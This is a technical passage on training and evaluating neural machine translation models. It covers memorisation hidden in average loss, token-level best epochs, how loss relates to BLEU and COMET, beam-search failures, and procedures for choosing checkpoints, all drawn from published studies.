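Suppose a model memorises 0.5% of its training pairs, and its loss on them falls from 2.0 nats per token to 0.05 (invented numbers). If these pairs are of average length, the mean training loss falls by only

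0.005 × (2.0 − 0.05) ≈ 0.01 nats

In a corpus of 5 million pairs, that would be 25,000 memorised pairs. A random sample of 3,000 training pairs would contain about 15 of them. The 0.01-nat change is also a quarter of the margin of error on the loss gap in the earlier example, which used samples of that size.

The validation loss can hide changes that cancel out. In this invented example, each group makes up a third of the validation tokens:

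| Target tokens | Loss at epoch 12 | Loss at epoch 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Rare | 2.50 | 2.44 |
| All | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The average is flat, although the model has started to overfit frequent tokens and is still getting better at rare ones.

### Different tokens, different best epochs

The loss on a single token falls much less smoothly than the average loss. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked individual validation tokens while training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. A typical token's loss stayed high for a while, dropped within a short part of the run and then levelled off. A given token's drop came at about the same point in runs with different random seeds. Many drops came early in training and progressively fewer came later, and together they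 add up to the familiar smooth curve.

In translation, Bao, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Token-level Fitting Issues of Seq2seq Models*, measured how far apart the best epochs of different tokens lie. They trained Transformers from English into German on 236,287 pairs of news commentary, with 2,169 pairs for validation and 2,999 for testing. They repeated the training with 40 random seeds and kept 20 checkpoints from each run, one per epoch, with the early-stopping checkpoint tenth. For each group of tokens they calculated two numbers:

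fitting-offset = epoch of the group's best fit − early-stopping epoch

potential-gain = accuracy at the group's best fit − accuracy at the early-stopping epoch

A negative offset means the model was already overfitting the group when training stopped, and a positive offset means it was still underfitting.

Bao and colleagues sorted the target tokens into three frequency groups, each covering about a third of all occurrences. On average, the models fitted high-frequency tokens best 3.7 epochs before the stopping point and low-frequency tokens best 5.8 epochs after it. Both offsets were far too consistent across the 40 models to be chance. But they had standard deviations of 3.4 and 3.3 epochs, so the offset in a single run could be much smaller or larger.

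Using the best epoch for each frequency group would have improved accuracy only slightly. The potential-gain was 0.05 percentage points for high-frequency tokens, 0.23 for medium-frequency ones and 0.73 for low-frequency ones, whose accuracy would have risen from 45.61% to 46.34%. Since the groups are about equal in size, overall accuracy would have risen by about a third of a point, which is more than any single checkpoint could achieve.

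Frequency was only part of the explanation. The models tended to overfit function words, such as articles and prepositions, and to underfit nouns. They also underfit some very common adjectives. The largest potential gain in any group was 3.55 points, for rare punctuation marks and symbols.

A better predictor was how much a token depends on distant context. In "I was quoted about 12 months", the word "12" is almost enough to predict "months". Bao and colleagues measured this dependence by comparing a token's probability given all the earlier target tokens with its probability given only the previous one, supplying the source sentence both times. The best fit came 2.7 epochs before the stopping point for tokens where the two probabilities differed most, and 8.2 epochs after it for tokens where they differed least. The second figure may really be higher, because they kept only ten checkpoints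 after the stopping point.

Sentence length mattered much less. Short, medium and long sentences all reached their best fit between 1.4 and 2 epochs after the stopping point. Training may therefore have stopped slightly early for the validation set as a whole, in which case part of the 5.8 epochs would not be specific to rare tokens.

The overall pattern also appeared in German-to-English translation, in a larger Transformer and on European Parliament text. Doubling the parliamentary data from 250,000 to 500,000 pairs reduced the potential-gains by about a quarter. In mBART, a pretrained model fine-tuned on the news data, high-frequency tokens still overfitted by about 1.5 epochs, but low-frequency tokens no longer had a significant offset.

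The optimiser may contribute to the underfitting of very rare tokens. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes. According to *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026), this estimate is largest just after a rare token has occurred and shrinks during the long wait for the next occurrence. The many small pushes that lower the token's probability therefore count for too much, and its predicted probability settles below its true frequency. For a token that occurs q times per token of text, with B tokens per batch, the size of the effect depends on

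κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB)

where β₂ sets how slowly the optimiser forgets old gradients. At κ = 1 the predicted probability is about 77% of the true frequency, and at κ = 10 about 3%. With the original Transformer's settings (β₂ of 0.98 and about 25,000 target tokens per batch), κ reaches 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 1.25 million. Bao and colleagues' low-frequency group consists mostly of commoner tokens, so this can explain only a small part of their result.

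When a model trains on a small corpus many times, validation loss worsens most on the tokens that are hard to predict. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model further on 100 million tokens of mathematical text, repeated up to 180 times. They split the validation tokens by how confidently the original model had predicted them. The loss on the easier half soon fell to nearly zero and stayed there, while the loss on the hardest quarter fell and then rose markedly. If the loss on that quarter rises by 0.4 nats and the loss on the other tokens stays the same, the average over all tokens rises by only 0.1 nats.

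Different stopping points may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that translation models underfit rare tokens, which are often hard to predict. The translation models stopped training near their lowest validation loss, while the language model trained far past its own. A developer therefore has to measure which group will overfit first.

### What a model learned from one particular pair

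A low loss on a training pair does not prove that the model memorised it. The model may assign a high probability to "The cat sleeps" because it translates well. Counterfactual memorisation separates the two explanations by comparing models that trained on the pair with models that did not:

CM(x, y) = average p(y | x) with the pair in training − average p(y | x) without it

Here x is the source sentence and y is the reference translation. *Memorisation Cartography* (Dankers, Titov and Hupkes, 2023) defines p as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long sentences do not score near zero just because of their length.

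This measure can also be computed from the loss instead of the probability, by subtracting the loss on a pair when it is in the training data from the loss when it is not. The average over all pairs is then the expected loss gap, provided that training and validation pairs come from the same population. A gap of 0.02 nats could mean that training on a pair always lowers its loss by 0.02 nats, or that it lowers the loss by 2 nats for 1% of pairs and does not change it for the rest.

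Dankers and colleagues trained 40 Transformers on random halves of a corpus, so that about 20 models had trained on any given sentence pair and about 20 had not. Training a new model without each pair in turn would have taken far too much computation. They did this for English into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian, with a million pairs for each language. Memorisation scores from the first 20 of the 40 models correlated at 0.94 with scores from the other 20.

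Four of their English–Dutch pairs show how the scores behave:

| English source | Dutch reference | With the pair | Without it | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave a few empty rows and columns…" | Almost word for word | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| "Then we had our little adventure up in Alaska…" | Leaves out the adventure | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| "There are periods and stages…" | Adds "likewise" | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
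| "…has been one big lie" | Has "life" instead of "lie" | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

High scores were rare, but more common for pairs with infrequent words, words split into many pieces, or long sentences. Badly mismatched pairs mostly had low scores, because the models failed to learn them even in 100 epochs. A search for memorised pairs will therefore miss much of the noise in a corpus.

Dankers and colleagues also removed groups of English–Dutch pairs with similar scores and trained new models on what remained. Removing pairs with high counterfactual memorisation generally lowered BLEU and the probability of reference translations the most. But these pairs also made the models more fragile. When they inserted an extra token into a source sentence, the model sometimes produced a translation with almost nothing in common with the reference, and this happened more often with training sentences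 that had high scores.

A pair's score can be high partly because the models trained without it got worse. As these models overfit their own data, the probability they give the missing pair may fall, which raises the score even if the models trained on it have learned nothing more about it. Dankers and colleagues trained their models for 100 epochs, so this may have affected some of their scores.

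Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter test, which counts a string as memorised only once its training loss falls below the lowest loss it reaches when left out of training. They trained language models on artificial languages generated by known grammars. Even by this test, a model had memorised some training strings by the epoch with the lowest average test loss. In an unpredictable language, it had memorised nearly all of them. Early stopping therefore does not always prevent memorisation.

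Memorisation can be estimated with fewer than 40 models. *TRAP* (2026) points out that two models trained in the same way on opposite halves of a corpus give an unbiased but noisy estimate. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, used ten models for English–German. For other language pairs, they compared the full model with a single model trained on 90% of the data, which gave rough scores for the remaining 10%.

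### Complete translations from incomplete sources

Another test needs only one model. If a model produces the full reference translation from only part of the source, it has probably memorised that translation. Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, call this extractive memorisation. They shorten a training source from the end, let the model choose its most probable token at each step, and count the pair as memorised if the model reproduces the full translation exactly from at most 75% of the source.

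They tested a large Transformer trained on 48.2 million English–German pairs:

| Copies in the training data | Pairs tested | Memorised | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 174 | 0.17% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 317 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 5,381 | 17 | 0.32% |
| 4 | 1,885 | 5 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 976 | 7 | 0.72% |
| Total | 208,242 | 520 | 0.25% |

Two copies of a sentence in the training data led to clearly more memorisation than one, but the rates for three to five copies are based on very few cases. If memorising a sentence lowered its loss from 2.0 to 0.05 nats, memorisation at the single-copy rate would lower the mean training loss by about 0.003 nats.

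One memorised source was "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses". Its reference translation, "Warum in Peru studieren?", leaves out "Spanish Courses". The model gave the same output when the source ended in "University Courses" or "Summer Courses". When the source began with "You study in Peru?" instead, the model translated the whole line, including the part about courses.

Raunak and Menezes made such changes systematically by replacing one word at a time with another that fitted the context. The model still produced the memorised translation after 52% of changes near the end of the source, 17% of those nearer the beginning and 8% of those to the first word. Memorising one sentence pair can therefore spoil the translation of similar sentences outside the training data.

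A model can also legitimately produce a translation from a shortened source, for instance when the reference is a loose paraphrase. Dankers and Raunak therefore excluded very short sources, text in the wrong language, pairs with very different lengths and pairs whose two sides were identical. Their large English–German model still extractively memorised about 36,000 pairs, or 0.07% of the corpus. The rates they report are instead percentages of the training translations that the model reproduced exactly from the full source, so they are not comparable with the 0.25% above.

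Their main experiment shows that a model can have a better average score and still memorise more. They trained two smaller English–German models of the same size, one on the original references and the other on translations generated by the large model, a technique called distillation. The distilled model had the higher test BLEU, 32.5 against 30.2, but it had also memorised about 22,000 of the original pairs, compared with 12,000 for the other model. Across five language pairs, distilled models had on average 57% more extractive memorisation, although the large model had reproduced only about 18% of the original references exactly.

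Extraction rates need to be compared with rates on text outside the training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could complete a text exactly from its first part. With a large enough training set and no duplicates, the success rate on training text was almost the same as on held-out text, so ordinary prediction explained the successes. A rate of zero does not rule out memorisation either. For some of the models, the loss alone distinguished training text from other text with an F1 score of 0.97 (1 is perfect), even though they could not complete any training text exactly.

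### When memorisation is useful

A model has to store the translation of "Munich" as "München" because no general rule produces it. It also has to store the translations of many idioms, whose meaning often cannot be worked out from their words. If a name occurs in only one training pair, a model trained without that pair may have no chance to learn it. The pair will then have a high counterfactual score, even though what the model learns from it is useful. This is probably one reason why removing high-scoring pairs did so much damage in Dankers and colleagues' experiment.

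Memorised material can also help a model handle new wording. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), language models memorised facts in a fixed form, then practised answering a question about half of them. Afterwards, they could answer differently worded questions about the other half. A memorised name is useful in the same way if the model can use it in sentences it has never trained on.

The Peru translation is harmful because the model ignores part of the source. The same could happen with a standard legal clause. Having memorised the wording helps when the clause is unchanged, but if a new contract changes the number of days' notice, the model might still produce the old number.

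Memorisation can fade later in training, as it did in Kocyigit and colleagues' contaminated runs. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and test sets into the training data of language models. The models memorised the inserted text less when the corpus was larger, and could forget it if it did not appear again. *Hubble* recommends placing sensitive text early in training. By the same reasoning, names and terms that a translation model should remember need to keep appearing until training ends.

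### A procedure for one trained model

1. **Save the loss of every token.** Follow the earlier procedure for re-evaluating the training loss, reference model included, but with a much larger sample of the training data. Record each token's frequency in the training data, the length of its sentence and the corpus it came from.

2. **Average the losses by group.** Use frequency groups with equal numbers of occurrences, as Bao and colleagues did, and repeat this for several checkpoints on either side of the lowest validation loss. Break the loss down by corpus as well. In Dankers and Raunak's English–German data, one of seven collections supplied 34.4 million of the 48 million pairs, and the smallest supplied 362,000. If the validation set had the same mix, a rise of a full nat on the smallest collection would change the average by less than 0.01. Small groups have large sampling errors, so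 report the number of sentences in each.

3. **Plot the distribution of losses per sentence.** Put training and validation sentences on the same plot and compare the lowest values. Suppose 0.9% of 300,000 training pairs have a loss below 0.05 nats per token, compared with 0.4% of 3,000 validation pairs (invented numbers). The excess of 0.5% suggests memorisation. The validation figure rests on only 12 sentences, so the excess has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points.

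4. **List the suspects.** Sort the training pairs by how far the model's loss lies below the reference model's loss on the same pair. This moves stock sentences that any good model predicts well down the list.

5. **Shorten and alter their sources.** Remove the last quarter of the source, then separately change a word near the end, a name or a number. If the output still contains the old name or number, the model is probably recalling it. Run the same tests on held-out sentences with similarly low losses.

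6. **Read the pairs that fail.** Keep the correct names and fixed phrases, and correct or remove references that leave out or contradict part of the source.

The held-out sentences in step 5 matter because BLEU against the old reference falls even when a model translates the altered source correctly. Tan and colleagues replaced every name in their test sentences and scored the output against the original references. Bloomz, whose training data included the test set, lost 10 to 20 BLEU points, but a Llama model with no known exposure to the test set also lost about 10. Checking whether the new name appears in the output avoids this problem.

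Paraphrasing the source is a less reliable test for memorisation. Bloomz still scored 62 BLEU when translating paraphrased Vietnamese sources into Tamil, although its Tamil translations scored close to zero on two other datasets.

Fine-tuning can sometimes correct memorised translations without retraining on corrected data. Raunak and Menezes put an exclamation mark in front of each memorised source and removed it from the output. This gave a new translation for 339 of the 520 pairs, usually a better one. They then fine-tuned the model for one epoch on these new translations and about 10,000 ordinary training pairs. The average score from a learned quality metric rose from 54.6 to 68.9 on the memorised sources, and BLEU on the regular test set rose from 32.9 to 33.5.

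## Checking whether lower loss means better translations

Raunak and Menezes judged their corrected model by its translations. Most developers check the validation loss far more often, because it takes less work to measure. A Transformer can score every token of a reference translation in one pass, but it has to generate its own translation one token at a time, and someone then has to judge the result. Relying on the loss instead of judging translations makes sense only if a lower loss reliably comes with better translations.

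### Where the loss predicts the score

Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, found a simple relation between loss and BLEU. They trained Transformers to translate Russian, German and Chinese into English, with 28 to 51 million sentence pairs available per language. The models had between 393,000 and 56 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers), and trained on anything from about 40,000 pairs to the full set. For one language pair and one vocabulary, the results roughly followed

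BLEU ≈ C × e^(−kL)

Here L is the validation loss in nats per token, and C and k are constants fitted to the models' scores. If the loss falls from L₁ to L₂, the predicted BLEU changes by a factor of e^(k(L₁ − L₂)).

Suppose k is 1.2 and a model has a loss of 1.70 and a BLEU score of 30 (all invented numbers). Lowering the loss to 1.60 would multiply BLEU by e^0.12, or 1.127, and bring it to 33.8. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats would raise BLEU by about 0.4 points.

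The formula cannot hold at every loss. In this example C is 30 × e^(1.2 × 1.70), or 231, so at losses below 0.70 the predicted score would exceed the maximum of 100. Gordon and colleagues also found that the relation became noisy at high losses, where scores were below about 15 BLEU.

The constants also have to be estimated again for each project, because they differed between language pairs and a new vocabulary changed C, though apparently not k. Losses per token are also hard to compare across vocabularies. For example, a total loss of 45 nats on a reference translation is 1.80 nats per token if the vocabulary splits the sentence into 25 tokens, but 1.50 if it splits it into 30.

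In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) trained more than 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, most of them on two language pairs at once. For English to German, the loss was almost linearly related to chrF on web text like the training data, and to the learned metric BLEURT on news. This is compatible with an exponential curve, which is nearly straight over a short range. The curve in the example above departs from a straight line by less than 1% between losses of 1.70 and 1.50.

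### When the source text came first

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues found that the relation between loss and translation quality depends on how the test set was made. They trained English-to-German and German-to-English models on 2.2 billion sentence pairs from the web, enough that a lack of data would not limit the models. They varied the number of layers in the encoder, the decoder or both from 2 to 64, and the largest model had about 3 billion parameters.

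For English-to-German translation, a "target-original" test set contains sentences originally written in German that a translator put into English. The model receives the English translation, and the reference is the original German. A "source-original" test set contains sentences originally written in English, so the reference is a translator's German.

| Test set | Reference | Loss as models grew | BLEU as models grew |
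|---|---|---|---|
| Target-original | Natural German | Fell | Rose |
| Source-original | Translated German | Fell | Rose, then declined |

On source-original text, the largest models had the lowest loss but lower BLEU scores than medium-sized models. BLEURT scores showed the same pattern, so the decline was not specific to BLEU. Training for too long does not explain it either, because the largest models scored below the medium-sized ones throughout training.

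People usually give a translation system text that was originally written in the source language. The source-original sets are therefore closer to everyday use, and they are the ones where the loss was misleading.

This is probably partly because translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than text written freely, so a fairly small model can learn most of what is predictable about it. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted curves to estimate the lowest loss that any model of this kind could reach on each test set. Their baseline model had to be 2.5 times as large to get within 0.05 nats of that limit on every source-original set, and 11 times as large to do so on the target-original sets.

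This explains why BLEU would stop rising, but not why it would fall. BLEU may fall because a larger model gives the reference more probability but gives some other translation even more than the reference. Suppose a medium-sized model assigns 0.20 to the reference for a short sentence and 0.15 to an alternative, while a large model assigns them 0.25 and 0.30. The large model has the lower loss on this sentence, but it will output the alternative. That translation may be just as good, in which case a metric that compares it with the reference would score it too low.

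The settings for generating translations may also have affected the results. The researchers tuned them for the baseline model and used them for every model, because tuning them for each one would have taken too much work. Different settings might have suited the large models better.

Even on target-original text, models with extra encoder layers had higher BLEU and BLEURT scores than models with extra decoder layers and the same loss. The researchers did not settle the cause. A large decoder may lower the loss partly by getting better at continuing German text from the correct preceding words, which helps less when it has to produce those words itself.

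### A higher loss with a better score

Label smoothing can raise both loss and BLEU. It raised the English–German Transformer's perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92 and its BLEU score from 25.3 to 25.8. A developer choosing between the two versions by plain loss would have picked the one with the lower BLEU score.

One proposed explanation is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Müller and colleagues grouped a Transformer's predictions by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This calibration error was 0.056 without label smoothing and 0.019 with it. Programs that generate translations compare candidates by their probabilities, so more accurate probabilities could lead to better choices.

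To test whether better calibration explains the BLEU gain from label smoothing, they took the model trained without smoothing and divided its raw scores by a constant, the same correction for overconfidence that can be applied to a rising validation loss. Dividing by 1.13 reduced the calibration error to 0.018, slightly better than smoothing did. BLEU improved a little but stayed below the smoothed model's score, so calibration accounts for only part of the gain.

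It also does not make the loss and BLEU agree again. The model trained without smoothing had the lower loss at every divisor tested.

### Pretraining on the wrong languages

In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained a 3-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model on web text, saved checkpoints, and fine-tuned each one on translations. They measured validation loss, BLEU and COMET on the translation task.

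When half the pretraining text was English and half French, more pretraining steadily improved both the loss and the scores for English-to-French translation. With English text alone, the loss still fell steadily, but BLEU fluctuated or fell after a certain amount of pretraining, at least when the fine-tuning set was small (42 million or 210 million tokens). COMET behaved similarly. When the fine-tuning set was the full 21 billion tokens of translations, pretraining made little difference.

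Pretraining only on German or only on Romanian also broke the relation for English to French, while pretraining only on French did not. But a poor match between languages is not enough to cause the problem. For English-to-German translation, BLEU rose steadily even after pretraining on French or Romanian alone, and the paper does not explain the difference. It does rule out overly short translations as the cause of the drop, because BLEU's penalty for short output never applied. The drop came from fewer matching word sequences.

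Isik and colleagues present the English-to-French results as a counterexample to Gordon and colleagues' exponential formula. The earlier experiments used no pretraining, so the formula may still hold for the models it was fitted to, but it cannot be assumed to hold for a language model fine-tuned for translation.

Research on language models still relies heavily on loss. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters after training on mixtures of repeated web text, with an average error of 0.15%. This loss was a perplexity-based average across five tests of knowledge and reasoning, none of them translation. They converted accuracy on these tests into perplexity because perplexity changes more smoothly, which makes it easier to predict. But the loss in the English-to-French experiments was smooth too, and the translations still sometimes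 got worse.

Kopiczko and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments did not involve translation either, but they showed that accuracy could rise along with the held-out loss. Together with the English-to-French case, this is a reason to measure translation quality directly when fine-tuning a language model.

### Continuing from its own words

Validation loss is computed with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words at each step. It therefore doesn't measure how well a model would continue after starting its translation of "Die Katze schläft" with "The dog". Researchers call this mismatch between training and use "exposure bias".

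In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) investigated whether exposure bias contributes to hallucinations, which are fluent or partly fluent translations unrelated to the source. They trained German-to-English Transformers on medical text, then tested them on medical text, software text, legal text, the Koran and film subtitles. Human judges classified 1–2% of the medical translations as hallucinations, compared with 33–35% of the translations of other text. In one hallucination, "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") was translated as "Do not pass it."

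The researchers then used teacher forcing to score two sets of English sentences against the unfamiliar sources: the correct translations and random medical sentences of the same lengths. The model gave higher probability to the correct translations for the first few tokens. After that, it gave the tokens of both sets about the same probability.

Once such a model has started the wrong sentence, its later predictions do little to stop it from finishing that sentence. On medical text, it favoured the correct first tokens much more strongly, so it seldom started the wrong sentence.

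To reduce exposure bias, Wang and Sennrich fine-tuned the models with minimum risk training. The model generates several candidate translations of a training sentence (four in this case), and training shifts probability towards those with higher BLEU scores. These are the results for models that had first trained with label smoothing:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU on medical text | 58.9 | 58.8 |
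| Average BLEU on other text | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Hallucinations on other text | 33% | 26% |

Minimum risk training, in which the model learns from its own output, helped on unfamiliar text but made no difference on familiar text. This fits the idea that exposure bias partly causes hallucinations, but doesn't prove it. Minimum risk training also replaces a token-by-token objective with a score for the whole sentence, and either change could have helped.

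Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters in general. Wang and Sennrich cite a 2018 argument that researchers had overstated the role of accumulating errors, and they conclude that this role varies considerably between datasets. A developer whose users translate text like the training data may gain little from correcting exposure bias.

### The most probable translation can be empty

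A model gives a probability to every possible translation, and a separate program picks one, usually by beam search. With a beam size of 4, the program keeps the four most probable partial translations, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the best four results. It repeats this until the best candidate is complete.

Beam search tries to find the most probable translation without checking them all. A larger beam considers more candidates, but this improves translations only up to a point. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows BLEU peaking at a beam size of 10 for an English–German Transformer, after which the translations become too short.

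Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, worked out what a perfect search would find. Adding a token can only lower the probability of a translation, so their program could safely discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. This made an exact search possible for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set:

| Search | BLEU | Output length relative to reference | Missed the most probable translation |
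|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% |

The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. All three rows come from the same weights, so they have the same validation loss.

A good model can assign a higher probability to an empty translation than to the reference. To use invented numbers, suppose each token of a 25-token reference has a loss of 0.5 nats, for a total of 12.5 nats. If the model also assigns a probability of 0.0001 to ending the translation immediately, the empty translation has a loss of 9.2 nats, so it is about 27 times as probable as the reference.

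This fault has almost no effect on the validation loss. Removing the 0.0001 would lower the loss on the first token by 0.0001 nats, and the average loss over 25 tokens by 0.000004 nats.

But a lower loss on the other tokens would help. At 0.3 nats per token, the reference would have a total loss of 7.5 nats, less than that of the empty translation, although a 40-token reference would still have a higher loss than the empty one. Consistent with this, the paper reports that a larger, more accurate Transformer gave the empty translation the highest probability for only 25.8% of the sentences, and that the base model did so for nearly all sources longer than 40 tokens.

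Stahlberg and Byrne also tried dividing each translation's log-probability by its length, a common remedy for short output. On the roughly half of the test set for which they could complete this search, the change raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, still below the 37.0 that ordinary beam search scored without the correction. They concluded that the problem lies in the models themselves, and that beam search works well partly because it fails to find the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability.

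Label smoothing is one source of the problem. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, point out that with smoothing of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the softened targets lower a translation's log-probability by at least 0.105 nats for every extra token. The targets also keep the probability of ending the translation at 0.000003 or more at every step. A model that had learned these targets perfectly would score an empty translation higher than any translation of more than about 120 tokens, even if there was no uncertainty about any word.

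They trained models with and without smoothing to translate from English, and measured BLEU with a small and a very large beam:

| Target language | Beam 4, no smoothing | Beam 4, smoothing | Beam 200, no smoothing | Beam 200, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 24.2 | 24.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| German | 40.3 | 40.0 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| French | 38.9 | 39.1 | 35.5 | 35.6 |
| Chinese | 28.6 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.7 |

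Scores fell with the large beam even without smoothing, so smoothing cannot be the only cause. The table also shows that smoothing does not always help at the usual beam size, since German scored slightly lower with it.

Liang and colleagues found that models trained with label smoothing were badly underconfident about whole translations, which they see as contradicting the calibration results of Müller and colleagues. For German, the 200 best candidates had a combined probability of 3.1%, but the reference was among them 13.6% of the time. Both findings could be right, because Müller and colleagues measured calibration on single tokens rather than whole sentences. If a model gives each of 25 tokens a probability of 0.9 when it should give 1, each error is small, but the sentence's probability falls to 0.07.

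### Is the model at fault, or the search?

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, replied that the empty translations result more from searching for the most probable translation than from a fault in the model. A model spreads its probability over a huge number of translations, so the most probable one may still be very improbable and unlike the rest. They proposed judging the model by random samples instead, with each token drawn according to its predicted probability.

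They trained Transformers, without label smoothing, to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each source sentence. On sentences held out from the training data, the samples matched the references fairly well in length and word choice, while beam search usually produced shorter translations. Empty translations were rare. Depending on the language pair and test set, 3% to 33% of source sentences had at least one among their 1,000 samples, and those that did had about 1.2 on average. At the upper end, that is about 0.04% of all samples.

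If no single translation stands out, a program can look for one that resembles many of the others. This is minimum Bayes risk decoding. It gives each candidate h the score

score(h) = average of u(yₛ, h) over the samples yₛ

where u measures the similarity of two translations, and it outputs the candidate with the highest score. An empty translation resembles almost none of the samples, so it scores badly even if it is the most probable.

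Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples and METEOR, a metric that compares words in two translations, to measure similarity. The table gives METEOR scores against the human references on news text for German and on the FLORES test sets for Nepali and Sinhala, averaged over both directions:

| How the output was chosen | German | Nepali and Sinhala |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Beam search | 37.1 | 24.3 |
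| Minimum Bayes risk | 34.4 | 26.0 |
| Best of 30 samples, using the reference | 38.3 | 28.9 |

The last row shows that the samples included good translations, but its method can't be used in practice because it needs the reference translation, which nobody has for a new sentence. Minimum Bayes risk beat beam search only for the languages with little training data. The comparison also favoured it, because the same metric was used to choose the translations and to score them.

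*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the most probable translation is a poor guide to a model, but argues that it is still worth asking why such bad translations get the highest probability. The two positions are easier to reconcile on the loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to human translations. The samples suggest that a model with a low loss has learned a good deal about those translations. But users receive a single output, and for German its score ranged from 23.6 to 37.1 depending on how a program chose it, while the loss stayed the same.

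### Choosing a checkpoint by its translations

The loss can still narrow the choice to perhaps ten checkpoints worth translating with, starting somewhat before the lowest loss and ending well after it. Within one run, the architecture, vocabulary and training objective stay the same, which removes several reasons for the loss and the translation scores to rank checkpoints differently.

If the translation scores of those checkpoints, plotted against their losses, lie close to a smooth curve, the loss is probably a reasonable guide to translation quality in similar runs later in the project. For pretraining, Isik and colleagues similarly recommend fitting a curve to the translation scores of the first few checkpoints and treating a failure to fit as a warning that the pretraining data suit the task badly.

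The validation set should contain sentences originally written in the source language, as users' sentences will be. All checkpoints should use the same beam size and length correction. A few other settings are worth trying on the last two or three candidates, in case the first settings favoured one of them.

Scoring translations with two metrics is safer than using one. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, fine-tuned translation models on translations in which professionals had marked the errors. Every 500 updates, they translated about 2,000 validation sentences and scored them with MetricX and COMET. MetricX had been trained on the same human annotations as the translation models, but COMET had not, so using both reduced the risk of favouring a checkpoint that scored well on MetricX without translating better. They reported final results on a separate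 test set.

They reversed the sign of COMET, because higher is better for COMET and lower is better for MetricX, and then chose the checkpoint with the lowest average of the two. But a plain average gives more weight to the metric whose scores vary more. On English–German, the base model and the professionals' annotated translations differed by 0.83 points in MetricX and 0.12 in COMET, so MetricX would have counted about seven times as much. Dividing each metric by its spread across the checkpoints before averaging avoids this.

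Learned metrics also have faults that two of them may share. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, gave COMET deliberately bad translations. The table shows average scores, where 1 is the highest:

| Output scored by COMET | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Translations from a real system | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| Empty lines | 0.335 | 0.392 |
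| Fluent sentences unrelated to the source | 0.373 | 0.434 |

If a German checkpoint left 5% of its translations empty, its average COMET score would fall by only about 0.025. COMET scores were also only slightly lower for translations in the wrong language. When the task was to translate into Ukrainian, Russian translations scored 0.807, compared with 0.832 for Ukrainian ones.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the COMET score to zero for output that is empty or in the wrong language, and adding a metric such as BLEU or chrF, which compares the text of the output directly with the reference. BLEU would give Russian output a very low score against a Ukrainian reference. But BLEU undervalues good paraphrases, so a disagreement between BLEU and COMET is a reason to read the translations rather than trust either metric.

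Scores also depend on the software version. An old version of COMET gave the same German translations 0.796 instead of 0.837, a difference large enough to reverse a comparison between checkpoints. Every checkpoint therefore needs scoring with the same version and settings.

The last step is to have people compare the two best checkpoints. In the annotations that Zhang and colleagues used, professional translators marked each error and gave it a penalty, so a lower total means a better translation. The penalty is 25 points for output that is not a translation at all, 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error.

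Human judgements vary too. In Wang and Sennrich's study, two judges gave a translation the same fluency rating 66% of the time and the same rating for faithfulness to the source 82% of the time. When one judge rated the same translation twice, the ratings agreed 87% of the time for fluency and 93% for faithfulness. The same person should therefore rate both checkpoints' translations of a sentence, without knowing which checkpoint produced which.

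Rating a few hundred sentences can reveal a large difference between two checkpoints, but not a small one. Suppose the difference in penalty points has a standard deviation of 4 per sentence (an invented figure). With 200 randomly chosen sentences, the average difference has a margin of error of about 0.55 points, or roughly one extra minor error in every two sentences. Halving that margin would take 800 sentences. The sentences on which the metrics disagree most are also worth reading, but their ratings should stay out of the average because they are not a random sample.

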